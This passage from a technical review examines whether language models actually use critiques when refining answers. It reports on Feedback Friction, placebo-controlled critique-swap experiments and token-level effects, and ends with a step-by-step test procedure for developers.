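With the model's own critiques, three of the four methods did about as well as GRPO or worse, as expected from the argument. The exception, MulFeRL, beat GRPO by 4.4 points, 62% of its gain with GPT-4o as critic. Its checker provides two of the sources of gain that the argument allows, outside information and selection. It is unclear how much the text of the self-critiques added, since an ablation on another model removed the additional attempts along with the critiques.

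### How much of a critique models use

A test can isolate how well a model uses critiques only if the critiques are correct. The critiques in the 2023 word-removal test were correct, but even the largest GPT-3 models got most of the sentences wrong.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version in *Feedback Friction*. When a solver failed a problem, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, if available, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the critique. The solver had up to ten attempts, and a problem counted as solved once it got a correct answer, so accuracy could not fall between attempts. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, all from late 2024 or early 2025.

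All the solvers levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using every sound critique. The best were still 15–25% short on the AIME 2024 problems and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Jiang and colleagues examined the questions that Claude 3.7 with extended thinking never solved, and found that most of the failures came from the solver failing to apply a clear critique rather than from a bad critique. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong, though they could have found the right option without any critique by crossing off the rejected ones. Forcing solvers to avoid earlier answers helped but did not close the gap. The team also ruled out several possible causes, including overconfidence and familiarity with the subject.

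The critiques helped. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed critiques and 46.6% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of thirty.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without the user's feedback, on 2,000 responses with artificial flaws and 1,000 from natural data, and checked whether each revision resolved the issue. The calculation used for the 2023 summaries also works here. If $a_0$ is the success rate without the critique and $a_1$ the rate with it, the critique fixed a net share of $(a_1-a_0)/(1-a_0)$ of the cases that failed without it.

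| Refiner and data | Without critique | With critique | Share turned around |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned for instructions, 2023 summaries | 30.8% | 49.6% | 27% |
| Small model, natural | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| Large model, natural | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Small model, artificial | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Large model, artificial | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |

The paper concludes that smaller models benefit more from feedback, which is true in percentage points, but mainly because they leave more issues to fix. The large model was more likely than the smaller ones to use feedback on an issue it would otherwise have missed. It still left over a third of such issues in natural data unresolved.

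Whether a model uses a critique also depends on the training objective. Song and colleagues note that the total reward of two attempts is still well defined when meaningless tokens replace the critiques, so a model can earn that reward while ignoring them. They tested this by replacing each critique with a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation did worse with these statements than with full critiques. With ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, the extra detail in the critiques did not noticeably improve first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves.

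### Swapping the critique for another one

Adding any text to a prompt changes what a model writes, so critiques need to be compared with a placebo as well as with no critique. A placebo keeps the form of the critique but removes its content. The simplest placebo is a real critique written for another problem.

A placebo control can overturn a result. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied models that write software tests and receive feedback on which inputs exposed which faults. Its placebo kept the number of detected faults but shuffled which inputs had exposed them. Compared with no feedback, the placebo changed the rate of detected faults by −6.24 points for a Qwen2.5 model and +3.23 points for a Qwen3.5 model. Real feedback differed from the placebo by only +0.13 and −0.50 points, and both confidence intervals include zero. Without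 the placebo, feedback would have appeared to harm one model and help the other. On another measure, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 points for Qwen2.5, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The placebo still showed how much progress the tests were making, so the comparison measures only the effect of knowing which inputs exposed which faults. The team added the placebo after seeing the first results.

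İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, planned the placebo in advance. Small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters made four attempts at each of 40 hard cases. They passed the public tests in 10 cases with real error information in the prompt and in 12 with a placebo that lacked the content. Training small add-on weights gave similar results. The models passed in 8 cases after training with real error information, 8 with no training, and 10 after training with mismatched errors and tasks. İşcan does not claim that content makes no difference, and 40 cases are too few to show that. If the two prompt conditions are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the effect of content runs from about −25 to +15 percentage points.

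*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, from October 2026, applies the swap to self-distillation. Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo-3 models wrote wrong solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles and to mathematics problems of two difficulty levels. Each model then reread its own solution with additional text $b$ in the prompt, which was either a reference solution or a critique. At every token the team measured how far $b$ shifted the model's next-token distribution, and how it changed the log-probability of the token the model had written:

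$$\Delta_t(b)=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,b,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

They then subtracted the same quantities for a critique of another problem's solution, or for another problem's reference solution, leaving the effect of the content.

A useful critique should shift the distribution most just after the first error and make the model's mistaken continuation less likely there. The table gives both effects in the 20 tokens after the first error, as ranges over the three tasks. The team measured each effect in standard deviations of the same quantity after error-free sentences, and subtracted the value for a randomly chosen error-free sentence.

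| Model | Text in the prompt | Shift at the error | Log-probability of mistaken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Its own critique | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Reference solution | +0.09 to +0.21 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Its own critique | +0.40 to +0.54 | −0.42 to −0.01 |
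| Olmo-3-32B | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.76 to +1.20 | −0.62 to −0.43 |

GPT-5.2's critiques passed the test on every task, while reference solutions had little effect at the errors. The critics saw the same reference solutions, so the difference comes from the form of the information. Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and gave a reason. When the team removed the reasons, the models' predictions still changed in the right place, but the probability of the mistaken text fell much less. On one puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B's critique of its own output listed five "errors" and called each one correct.

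The swap covers only these probabilities. In a small training experiment, critiques raised accuracy on larger puzzles by 5.5 points over GRPO, but the experiment did not include training on swapped critiques, so some of the gain may come from the additional loss term itself. At test time, on problems it had failed eight times, Olmo-3-32B succeeded in 9.3% of attempts with a critique and 4.3% without one. However, the attempts with a critique restarted at the sentence the critic had flagged, while the others restarted at a fixed point, so the restart point may explain some of the difference. Every critic saw the reference solution, so none of this is evidence that models can correct themselves unaided.

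### Running the test

A developer can find out which of the two failures is present with the following steps.

1. Test the critic without the refiner. For about 100 prompts, take one output known to be good and one known to be bad, and collect a critique of each. Show a reader the prompt and the two critiques, and ask which belongs to the bad output. If the likelihood is flat, the reader will be right about half the time, and will reach 60 out of 100 by luck in fewer than 3% of trials.
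2. Shuffle the critiques so that every output receives one written for another prompt, of similar length and severity.
3. Generate refinements with the output's own critique, with the swapped critique and with no critique, and draw fresh outputs as a fourth condition. Use the same number of samples in each, and select at random or with a judge that cannot see the critiques.
4. In every condition, measure quality, and measure how often the result deals with the main point of the output's own critique.
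5. Apply the rule that İşcan proposes. The real critique must first beat the condition without critiques and then the placebo. The first comparison matters because a swapped critique can confuse the refiner, which would make a useless critique look good.

| Own critique against swapped: main point | Own critique against swapped: quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | The refiner ignores the critiques, or they are all alike |
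| Dealt with more often | No difference | The refiner follows critiques that have no bearing on quality |
| Dealt with more often | Better | The critiques are informative and the refiner uses them |

The first step helps separate the two explanations in the top row. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) uses a related check, comparing a model's review of one scientific paper with human reviews of another from the same field. If the overlap is hardly lower than with human reviews of the same paper, the model's reviews are generic. This check detects critiques that would fit any paper, but not specific critiques that are irrelevant to quality.

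Detecting effects on quality takes far more data than detecting effects on content. Detecting a difference like the 18.8 points in the 2023 study with 80% probability takes about 100 prompts per condition, while detecting the 4.5-point difference in quality would take about 1,800. Using the same prompts in all conditions usually lowers both numbers.

If the refiner does not use good critiques, the developer can try a stronger refiner or change how it receives the correction. In *In-Place Feedback* (2025), an expert edits the faulty passage directly and the model continues from there. This consistently worked better than describing the fault in a further message, though in the large-scale experiments a model took the expert's place. With this method, the edited text becomes part of the refinement, so the editor's wording enters $q$.

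A model can pass the test with refinements and still lose the benefit in training. To check for this, the developer can train one copy of the model on refinements from real critiques and another on the same number of refinements from swapped critiques, then compare the two on new prompts without critiques. For self-distillation, the developer can start with a check that takes less compute, by scoring the same answers under real and swapped critiques before training.
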